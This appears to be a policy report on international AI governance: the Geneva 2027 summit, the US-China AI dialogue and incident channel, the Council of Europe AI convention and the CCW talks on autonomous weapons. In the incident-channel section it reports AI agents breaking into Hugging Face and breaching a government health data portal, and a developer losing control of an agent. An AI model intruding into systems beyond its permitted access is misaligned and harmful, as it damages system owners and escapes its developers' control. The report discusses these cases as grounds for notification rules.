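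Martin answers the critics mainly by arguing that without Bletchley there would have been no meeting at all, since nobody was offering to hold a better one. He adds that bureaucracies, including large technology companies, need deadlines. President Biden issued his executive order on AI two days before Bletchley. Some journalists thought the United States had upstaged Britain, while Martin suggested that a smaller country's summit had pushed a superpower to act. The White House had been working on the order for months, so the summit probably affected the order's date more than its content.

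His argument is convincing for 2023, when governments had hardly discussed these risks together. It is less convincing for later summits, because governments now have other places to meet and a large summit takes up months of officials' time. Whenever a summit's results lasted, a government paid for the work and gave it to a permanent office. Britain funds the report's secretariat, and each member of the network pays its own staff. Promises without this support held only as long as everyone found them convenient. Anyone with a request for a future host would do better to ask for a body with a budget than for stronger wording in the declaration.

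### The G7's Hiroshima process

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, offers another way to start. Its presidency rotates among its members every year, so no government has to volunteer to host. The country that holds it hosts the leaders and sets much of the agenda. Japan held the presidency in 2023, and at the Hiroshima summit in May, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and the other leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI before the end of the year. This was a loose negotiating mandate, with a subject and a deadline. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications led the work.

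On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders endorsed the results, which were eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after they release a model, report on its capabilities and limits, and protect it from theft.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries with a permanent staff in Paris, then designed a system for companies to report on their compliance. It launched the system in February 2025, and about 20 organisations had filed reports by that spring. Around 50 countries support the process through a "friends group" that Kishida launched in 2024.

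Japan's process had advantages over a summit series that depends on volunteer hosts. Seven governments with similar outlooks could agree quickly, their sherpas already knew each other, and the OECD could continue the work after the presidency moved to Italy and then Canada. But companies still choose whether to report, and China is not a member of the G7. The process is therefore useful for comparing what developers in allied countries do, but poorly suited to an agreement that China has to keep.

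The presidency can also rotate to a government with other priorities. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and is unlikely to use it to expand international rules on AI. It could still use the group to compare testing methods or share warnings about cyberattacks, both of which fit its stated policy.

### How Geneva came to host the 2027 summit

The Swiss bid began at the Paris summit in February 2025, when Albert Rösti, the minister who heads the department for the environment, transport, energy and communications (UVEK in German, DETEC in English), suggested that Geneva could host a summit in 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland* reports that he told journalists the government still had to discuss the idea, but that it would be good for the position of Swiss universities and companies.

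India hosted the 2026 summit in New Delhi. On 25 June 2025, Switzerland's Federal Council, a cabinet of seven ministers who decide together, announced that it intended to host the 2027 summit. It assigned the preparations to the foreign ministry and the Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), and told them to work with India (Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). In January 2026 the council confirmed the plan, but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. It had found the money in existing budgets and expected further contributions from third parties (Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that Switzerland was ready to host in 2027 and that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026).

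Rösti took a year to turn his remark into a decision, far longer than Sunak did. A Swiss president chairs the Federal Council for one year and cannot overrule the other ministers, so outsiders will gain less by winning over the Swiss president than by winning over the French president.

On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council (2026) set the summit's direction and appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate. Gianotti, a physicist, ran the particle research centre CERN from 2016 to 2025. She coordinates the project, recruits senior participants and is expected to suggest initiatives and results. DETEC leads the preparations together with the foreign ministry and the department for economic affairs, education and research. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* names two of the officials involved in April: Thomas Schneider, vice-director of the communications office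 within DETEC, and Markus Reubi, who led the project at the foreign ministry. A written proposal should probably go to them as well as to Gianotti.

The government puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Companies may sponsor the event, but the Federal Council has said their money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reported in August that, to save money, the government would not hold a meeting of heads of state and government.

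Cash's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* had given more detail in July. Switzerland planned to invite the leaders of the four earlier host countries and of its neighbours, and mainly the ministers responsible for AI from everywhere else. If that plan holds, the leaders invited would include Modi and whoever succeeds Macron as French president in May 2027, but not Trump or Xi. Ministers usually know the subject better than their leaders, and Rösti expects more concrete results from them. But they come with instructions, and few can make a new concession on the spot, so officials will have to finish any text on serious risks before the summit opens, as they did at Bletchley.

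### What Rösti wants from the summit

The official theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", has two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Both could cover almost any topic, so Rösti's own statements are a better guide to the agenda.

Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that he told an industry forum in Bern in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. Cash reports that in July, after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI, he said he would regret it if the risks of AI ended up at the centre of the summit. He thought the UN should propose a minimum of regulation, while the industry should introduce a system for certifying companies that follow good practice. He also expected Switzerland to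 have limited influence, saying the United States would not wait for Swiss recommendations and then follow them.

Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that Rösti wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further in the Emirates a year later. He told the newspaper that he did not want to stifle innovation and that too many rules might keep companies away from Switzerland. So without outside pressure, the Geneva summit would probably resemble the one in Paris, with a short text on trust and a large exhibition of Swiss research.

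### When the agenda can still change

Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that in October, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house, asked for the risks of AI to be at the centre of the summit. They wanted Switzerland to do more than be a good host, and called for more resources and an explicit target. Each group put forward the same motion, a formal instruction to the government.

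The motion would require the Federal Council to work at Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. On 19 November the Federal Council said it was willing to accept the motion but gave no reasons, according to Cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*.

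Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues had also made a more ambitious request, a motion for the government to use the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement to control severe risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the Federal Council opposed the motion, although it shared some of the concern behind it. Together, the Swiss government's two answers show that it will discuss common standards for dangerous models but does not want Geneva to be the start of a treaty.

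Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament and one of the motion's sponsors, writes in *Parldigi direkt* that ministers hesitated at first but have since spoken about the summit more ambitiously (Andrey 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but accepting the motion is hard to reconcile with Rösti's wish in July to keep risks away from the centre. Andrey wants Geneva to become for AI what Basel is for large banks, a place where countries negotiate rules for the greatest risks. He also proposes turning Switzerland's cybersecurity testing institute into an independent tester of AI, because developers now largely examine their own models.

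The next formal step is a vote in the National Council. A Swiss motion binds the government only if both chambers adopt it, so the Council of States, the upper house, would also have to agree. Its March 2027 session is probably the last one that leaves enough time before the summit, so supporters of the motion should be talking to its members now. Even a binding motion would only determine what the Swiss government proposes, and other governments could still refuse.

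The government has settled the dates, venue, theme and two priorities, but the content of the declaration and of any joint initiatives still seems to be open. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the communications office where Schneider works, describes the framework as open enough to take in new developments. It also says that outsiders can take part through "Road to Geneva", a series of events that includes consultations for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Organisers can announce their own events on the summit's website. On 1 December, Indian and Swiss officials and researchers held one of these events in Bengaluru, on public computing infrastructure, according to Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*.

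Discussion at a public panel may never reach the people who draft the declaration, but the invitation-only roundtable that Schneider and Reubi helped to chair on 1 April led to a written report for the government. In that report, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), participants asked for continuous working groups in several languages and better access for smaller states. An organiser who wants influence should invite an official from one of the two departments and give them a page of proposed wording.

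The official announcements give no closing date for proposals. Judging by Bletchley, where officials drafted the text in the two months before the summit, negotiators will probably work on the Geneva text between March and May 2027. The best time to suggest a new subject is before March. After that, a proposal needs a government to put it forward in the negotiations, and the former hosts are good candidates. Britain has a particular reason to help because it wants international AI standards ready for the G20 summit in Manchester, five months after the Geneva summit.

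A minimum standard would also need someone to maintain it after June. According to NDTV, Rösti wants to set up stable processes for international dialogue on AI, but he has not said which office would run them. The network of safety institutes could do the technical work if its members agreed, and the declaration could include a request that they report back to the 2028 summit. Reporting there would require the consent of the Emirati government, which has had a minister for AI since 2017 and will choose the summit's theme. India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before its own, and the Swiss worked with India long before they took over, so the Emirates may well have a say in the Geneva text. It makes sense to send any proposal meant to last beyond 2027 to the Swiss and Emirati governments at the same time.

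## The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, with a long break after Donald Trump returned to office. Both before and after the break, the presidents raised the subject themselves and then handed it to people they trusted. President Biden relied on his national security adviser and a few other officials. Trump chose his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who deals with He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's trade talks.

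| Meeting | For the United States | For China | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | President Joe Biden | President Xi Jinping | Agreement to open government talks |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, Foreign Ministry | Exchange of views |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden | Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
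| Beijing, May 2026 | President Trump | Xi | Agreement to launch a dialogue |
| New York and Washington, 20–23 September 2026 | Bessent | He | First session of the dialogue |
| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | Trump | Xi | Dialogue and incident channel announced |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump | Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent |

### From Woodside to Lima

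Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. Wang and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, handled the preparations, and officials from the two governments met in Geneva six months after the presidents' agreement.

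That meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon changed the subject to American export controls on chips. The US presidential election was also less than six months away, which gave Chinese officials good reason to wait for the result.

Two Americans who worked on the talks explain the Chinese attitude differently. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and that they found loss of control abstract because Chinese companies were busy applying AI rather than racing to build the most powerful systems. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China is so uninterested. He thinks its developers are behind because they lack computing power,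 not because they chose a different path.

If Sullivan is right, real incidents should make Chinese officials more willing to discuss loss of control in further talks. If Remler is right, they already understand the danger and may ask for chips or other concessions in return for limits.

The two governments discussed a second round but did not hold one before Biden left office. Biden and Xi did reach one agreement, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement covered only the decision to use the weapons, which leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning or planning, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. It included no means of checking compliance. Sullivan, who called it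 "a breaking of the seal", valued it mostly as a precedent.

### The pause and the model that ended it

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found them uninterested. But when Xi met Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Xi named AI among the areas in which the two countries could work together, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases (Fortune, 2025).

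The White House changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview. The company withheld the model from public release because hackers could have used it to break into computer systems. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's trip to Beijing in May. The Americans did not want criminals or terrorists to get such a model, while the Chinese had to consider what an American one could do to their networks. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

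Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said that week that almost no American policymakers favoured formal discussions with China on AI governance. The White House went ahead with the proposal anyway, which shows that only a few people have to agree before talks can begin.

The first public news came from Bessent, who told CNBC during the Beijing summit that the two governments would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covered aircraft, farm goods and two new boards for trade and investment, but did not mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

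### Why the trade negotiators have the file

Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September, joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and their teams continued the talks in Washington until 23 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on the incident channel during the first weekend.

According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two men set up the AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for trade consultations, which they already led. The ministry listed the consensus on AI among the results of the trade round and said the dialogue's first session had taken place during that round. Some reports, including Yeni Şafak's, call the November session the first, but both governments spoke of a "next" exchange, which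 fits the ministry's account.

Bessent and He were probably chosen mainly for convenience. They had been negotiating over tariffs since the spring of 2025, so they knew each other, had staff in place and could take questions straight to their presidents. The other American candidates had drawbacks. China had sanctioned Secretary of State Marco Rubio in 2020, when he was a senator, and a spending law restricts the White House science office's work with China. The Treasury also helps develop the government's secret benchmark for frontier models.

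The arrangement gives AI two negotiators who meet often and have their leaders' confidence, but they also handle the dispute over chip exports that spoiled the Geneva talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who expected the new dialogue to cover more topics than the one in 2024, told AFP in May that keeping chip exports for separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The two governments could still formally separate the subjects, since He can complain about chips in a trade session and leave them out of the AI session. But because the same people lead both, either side could hold up progress on AI to gain something on tariffs. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the two officials will have to manage a trade war while trying to prevent a misunderstanding over AI.

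### The September agreement

Trump and Xi approved the results at the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together. In both, the governments announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) use "AI" throughout. Neither official text defines an incident or specifies what one government must tell the other.

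The presidents described the agreement very differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters afterwards that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". Xi had told him that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

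Trump's remarks limit what his negotiators can offer China. Bessent can offer warnings and general discussion, but would have trouble agreeing to share technical details of American models or to slow their development.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between their armed forces. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but an incident involving a military system could fall under both. The officials drafting it should settle early who calls whom in such a case.

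### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went further than the September texts, which did not mention testing.

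Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, with Bessent and Rubio beside Trump. China promised more cooperation on AI and drug control in its readout, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The American government did not immediately publish its own account.

On CNBC the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Later in the interview he gave a narrower version, saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

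The Chinese account is more general. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent alongside a similar statement from Xinhua, which does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

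Xi had used almost the same phrase about human control at the White House in September. He may have only repeated it in Shenzhen, and the Americans may have applied it to the armed forces. Or he may have agreed to more in private and not wanted to publish it. Bessent was in the room and insisted on the point, so his account deserves some weight, but it is currently the only evidence of a Chinese commitment on military AI beyond nuclear weapons.

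Bessent's two versions would also have different effects. A rule requiring a person to take part in every military decision that involves AI would cover defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles within seconds. A rule about major operations would change very little, because both armed forces presumably want a commander to order those anyway. Neither version defines "involved", so an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it could count as involved.

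Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on AI's recommendations. He added that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, work that unofficial groups could do before the governments are ready.

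The Lima commitment is narrower than the Shenzhen agreement but much firmer, because it concerned a single identifiable decision and both governments published it. To make the Shenzhen agreement as firm, the two presidents would need to approve one written sentence. The Pentagon and China's Central Military Commission would then have to turn it into orders, because Bessent and He have no authority over the military.

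### The November session and the G20 in Miami

On 21 November, the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November. Officials were preparing it within the trade mechanism and had already met in person and online to settle the agenda and the participants. It is unclear whether the session took place that day and who attended. The US Treasury and the Chinese Commerce Ministry are the best places to ask, because their ministers and negotiators have run the process since September.

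On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and China still had to work out the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic goal for the talks was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

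Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. The trade truce and the chip dispute will probably take up most of their time. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects Chinese officials to negotiate "night and day" before the summit to prevent more export controls. The new US Congress meets in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats are preparing to press for stricter limits on chip sales to China.

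Miami is therefore a good opportunity for a small agreement on AI that officials have settled beforehand. The presidents could announce the contact points for the incident channel or publish the sentence on military decisions. Adding a new subject would be much harder, particularly as Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### What the incident channel still needs

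Neither country has complete domestic reporting rules yet, and what Bessent can promise depends partly on the procedures that the Super Intelligence Force is designing. Even a strict reporting law would not make warnings immediate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI says it did not find out until 20 July that they were probably responsible. Until then, it could not have told the American government whose agents they were.

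The notification threshold is harder to agree on. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American system and might well have suspected an American intelligence agency. A quick message that a company had lost control of an agent could have calmed them, but such a message would be most useful in the first hours, when the sender knows the least about what happened.

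This is a reason to base the threshold on whether an incident may affect the other country, and not only on how much damage it has caused. Governments adopted a similar test after the Chernobyl disaster in a 1986 convention, which requires a state to give notice of a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect another state's safety. For AI, the two governments could require a short preliminary warning whenever an agent may have entered a network in the other country, and allow the sender to correct it later. They would still need common definitions, and a scholar at a Chinese state institute has proposed that they start with those.

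The channel also needs staff who can answer alerts at any hour, which Bessent and He cannot do themselves. Paul Triolo, the technology analyst, thinks that both countries would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre has expertise in the models but is small, while the cybersecurity agency CISA has more experience of emergencies. China would have to choose among several ministries. The staff chosen should be able to send a first warning without asking a minister, and should practise using the channel. The operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour so that they would notice a fault before they needed the line.

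The two governments also have to decide what to leave out of a warning. A detailed report could reveal an unrepaired security flaw, a model's capabilities or how an intelligence agency noticed the problem. Triolo says that whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect such information. They could start with a form that gives the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the developer has stopped it and whom to call. Such a form would not require Trump to "open up" American technology. Each side would also want the other to promise not to exploit a flaw it learns about from a warning. That promise would be hard to verify, so officials will probably describe an incident's effects and keep the flaw secret until someone has repaired it.

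### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult for both. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, also said after Shenzhen that he did not expect summits to change the relationship substantively.

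McGuire is probably right to doubt that ambitious agreements are possible. Neither president has offered to slow development, and a country that hopes to overtake its rival has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind. He still thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build a little confidence between them.

Triolo answers that an incident channel could remain useful when tension rises. The two sides would not need to trust each other's intentions, as long as both wanted to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The Shenzhen meeting gives this view some support, since the presidents discussed AI safety there despite the new American chip restrictions.

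But a more serious dispute than one over exports could stop the talks. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have often cut military contacts to show displeasure, and could do the same with an AI channel if it ran through a minister's office. They would have less reason to close a duty desk that exchanges short technical warnings, because closing it would send a weaker political signal and China would stop receiving the warnings.

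Bessent and He are well placed to create the channel, but once it exists, it should not depend on the trade talks. Before the truce runs out in January, they could agree in writing that the technical staff will keep exchanging alerts even if every other meeting under the mechanism stops.

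## Treaty negotiations and their voting rules

Trump and Xi could announce an incident channel as soon as they both agreed. When dozens of governments negotiate a treaty, the number that must agree depends on the forum's rules. The Council of Europe can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and it finished a convention on AI and human rights after two years of talks. Decisions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, are made by consensus. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to work out an instrument by 2028, but they did not settle whether it will be binding.

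### How the Council of Europe made its convention

The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, makes the Council of Europe's decisions. The states' ambassadors in Strasbourg handle most of the business between ministers' meetings. In September 2019 the committee set up a group of experts, CAHAI, to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible and what it might contain. In 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over and began to negotiate. Separating the study from the negotiations probably helped with hesitant governments, because they could agree to a study without agreeing to a treaty.

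Thomas Schneider, the Swiss communications official who is now helping to prepare the Geneva summit, chaired the negotiating committee. Eleven non-member states took part. Data Phoenix lists the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See, which have observer status, and Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Non-member delegates could propose wording but not vote. The two governments most likely to object to a human rights treaty were absent, because the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 and China did not participate.

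Data Phoenix reports that 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other international organisations were also involved in the talks. In early 2023, however, delegates moved the drafting into a closed group of potential parties, largely because the United States wanted it. After that, outsiders who wanted particular wording in the text needed a government to propose it.

### What the Europeans gave up for an American signature

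The delegates argued longest about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to bind public authorities and to let each government choose whether to include companies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted companies covered, as they are under the EU's AI Act.

Under the compromise in Article 3, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address" the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the article does not define.

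The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the first three declarations, which differ accordingly. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the main obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Norway also accepted the main obligations for companies. Ukraine chose other measures but did not name any. An American administration that wanted to ratify could do the same as Ukraine and require nothing new of American developers.

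Governments also limited how far the convention applies to their security services and armed forces. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence.

A less prominent exemption covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This may be the most important of the three exemptions for AI safety, because a lawyer could argue that it covers accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The negotiators would presumably have written a clearer rule if they had had such an event in mind.

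The voting rules did not force the Europeans to accept any of this. The Committee of Ministers can open a treaty for signature if two thirds of the votes cast, and a majority of all members, are in favour. If all 46 members vote, 31 votes are enough, and EU countries hold 27. The EU countries and four other governments could in principle have adopted a stricter text over the objections of the United States, which had no vote, but the Europeans preferred a text that the United States would sign.

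The United States signed the convention on the first day, but Trump took office four and a half months later, and there is no indication that he will send it to the Senate. The European negotiators weakened the treaty for every party and have so far gained only a US signature. Their choice was still defensible in early 2024, when nobody knew who would win the election, and the flexible wording has also appealed to other governments. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, specifically praised it when his country signed in May 2026, according to Meta.mk.

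### Signed by 21, ratified by one

The foreign ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and scheduled the signing for a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius that September, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists the ten signatories that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU.

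By 23 October 2026, the Dutch database showed 21 signatures and one ratification, which the EU had deposited on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. It therefore cannot be in force in December 2026, even if several governments have ratified it since October.

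The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not itself a member. No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Britain, Ukraine and several Balkan countries. Anyone who wants the convention to take effect would do better to approach those governments than France or Germany.

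None of them seems to be in a hurry to ratify. Filkov said that North Macedonia would next examine what ratification required and adapt its laws, with help from experts and civil society. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but gave its justice department until the end of 2026 just to prepare draft legislation for consultation. The wait after the two years of negotiation may well last three years or more.

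Bringing in new countries will become harder after the treaty enters into force. A state that helped negotiate the text can join by signing and ratifying it. Uruguay, for example, signed in September 2025 and may ratify. Any other country outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties, even though the Council can make the treaty itself by majority. If China asked to join, one small country among the parties could refuse.

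### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that not all autonomous weapons use AI, and that a drone whose pilot chooses the target isn't autonomous in this sense. The CCW is a natural place to discuss these weapons because its parties can add protocols, which are separate treaties attached to the main one, for new types of weapon. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others.

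The parties began cautiously. They asked for an informal meeting of experts in 2013 and had held three by 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025).

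Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group and kept a draft that delegates revised at every session. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins with the condition that there is no consensus on any part until there is consensus on the whole. Any delegation could therefore reopen text that the others considered settled. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments at one session in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

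*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records an earlier dispute over similar language, the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Britain, Germany, Brazil and others supported it. Russia called it subjective, the United States said it was a new term that humanitarian law did not require, and Israel also opposed it. The negotiating group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after edits to such language.

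Under a consensus rule, a government can also hold up the procedure itself. Since 2022, Russia has complained that observers, including the EU and campaign groups, use the meetings to accuse it. In 2024, the parties could not confirm their rules of procedure and continued informally. In 2025, they shortened the annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Nearly 50 states protested against attempts to exclude observers in a paper submitted by Australia (2025), but under the consensus rule they could not outvote a government that objected.

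In September 2026 the Russian delegate agreed to the rules for a preparatory meeting only on the understanding that observers would keep to their specialities and not accuse any state. He said the decision would otherwise be "null and void", according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026).

### One week in November

The review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November with three proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. Russia thought a binding protocol premature and excessive, according to Kommersant.

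Russia objected to observers again on the first morning, so the parties could not adopt an agenda. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the president of the conference, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was still looking for a solution six hours later. Delegates had to cancel several formal meetings during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and reached a compromise only after negotiating through Friday night.

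Thöni said afterwards that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (remarks from Swiss radio and television, translated in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). English-language accounts of the mandate use "elaborate" instead of "develop". The expert group has two years to draft the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She regretted that the procedural disputes had left no time to review how states were carrying out the existing protocols.

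The parties postponed the decision on a binding protocol, setting a two-year deadline that looks like a compromise between one year and five. The experts who will make the recommendation also work by consensus, so the United States and Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028 as they did in 2026. The Trump administration will be in office for the whole period.

Russia attracted most of the blame, but it was not the only obstacle. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet France and Germany had joined a paper in favour of moving to negotiations, submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025). A government that supports negotiations may still not want a treaty, so campaigners should ask about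 each separately.

China's position is unclear. It abstained in October when 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee to back negotiations, but a month later, according to Antena 3, it was among the states willing to consider a new protocol. In 2023 it said it would support a ban on "fully autonomous" lethal weapons once states had agreed on a definition and conditions were ripe. Its own definition has been so narrow that few planned weapons would meet it.

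### Who speaks for a state

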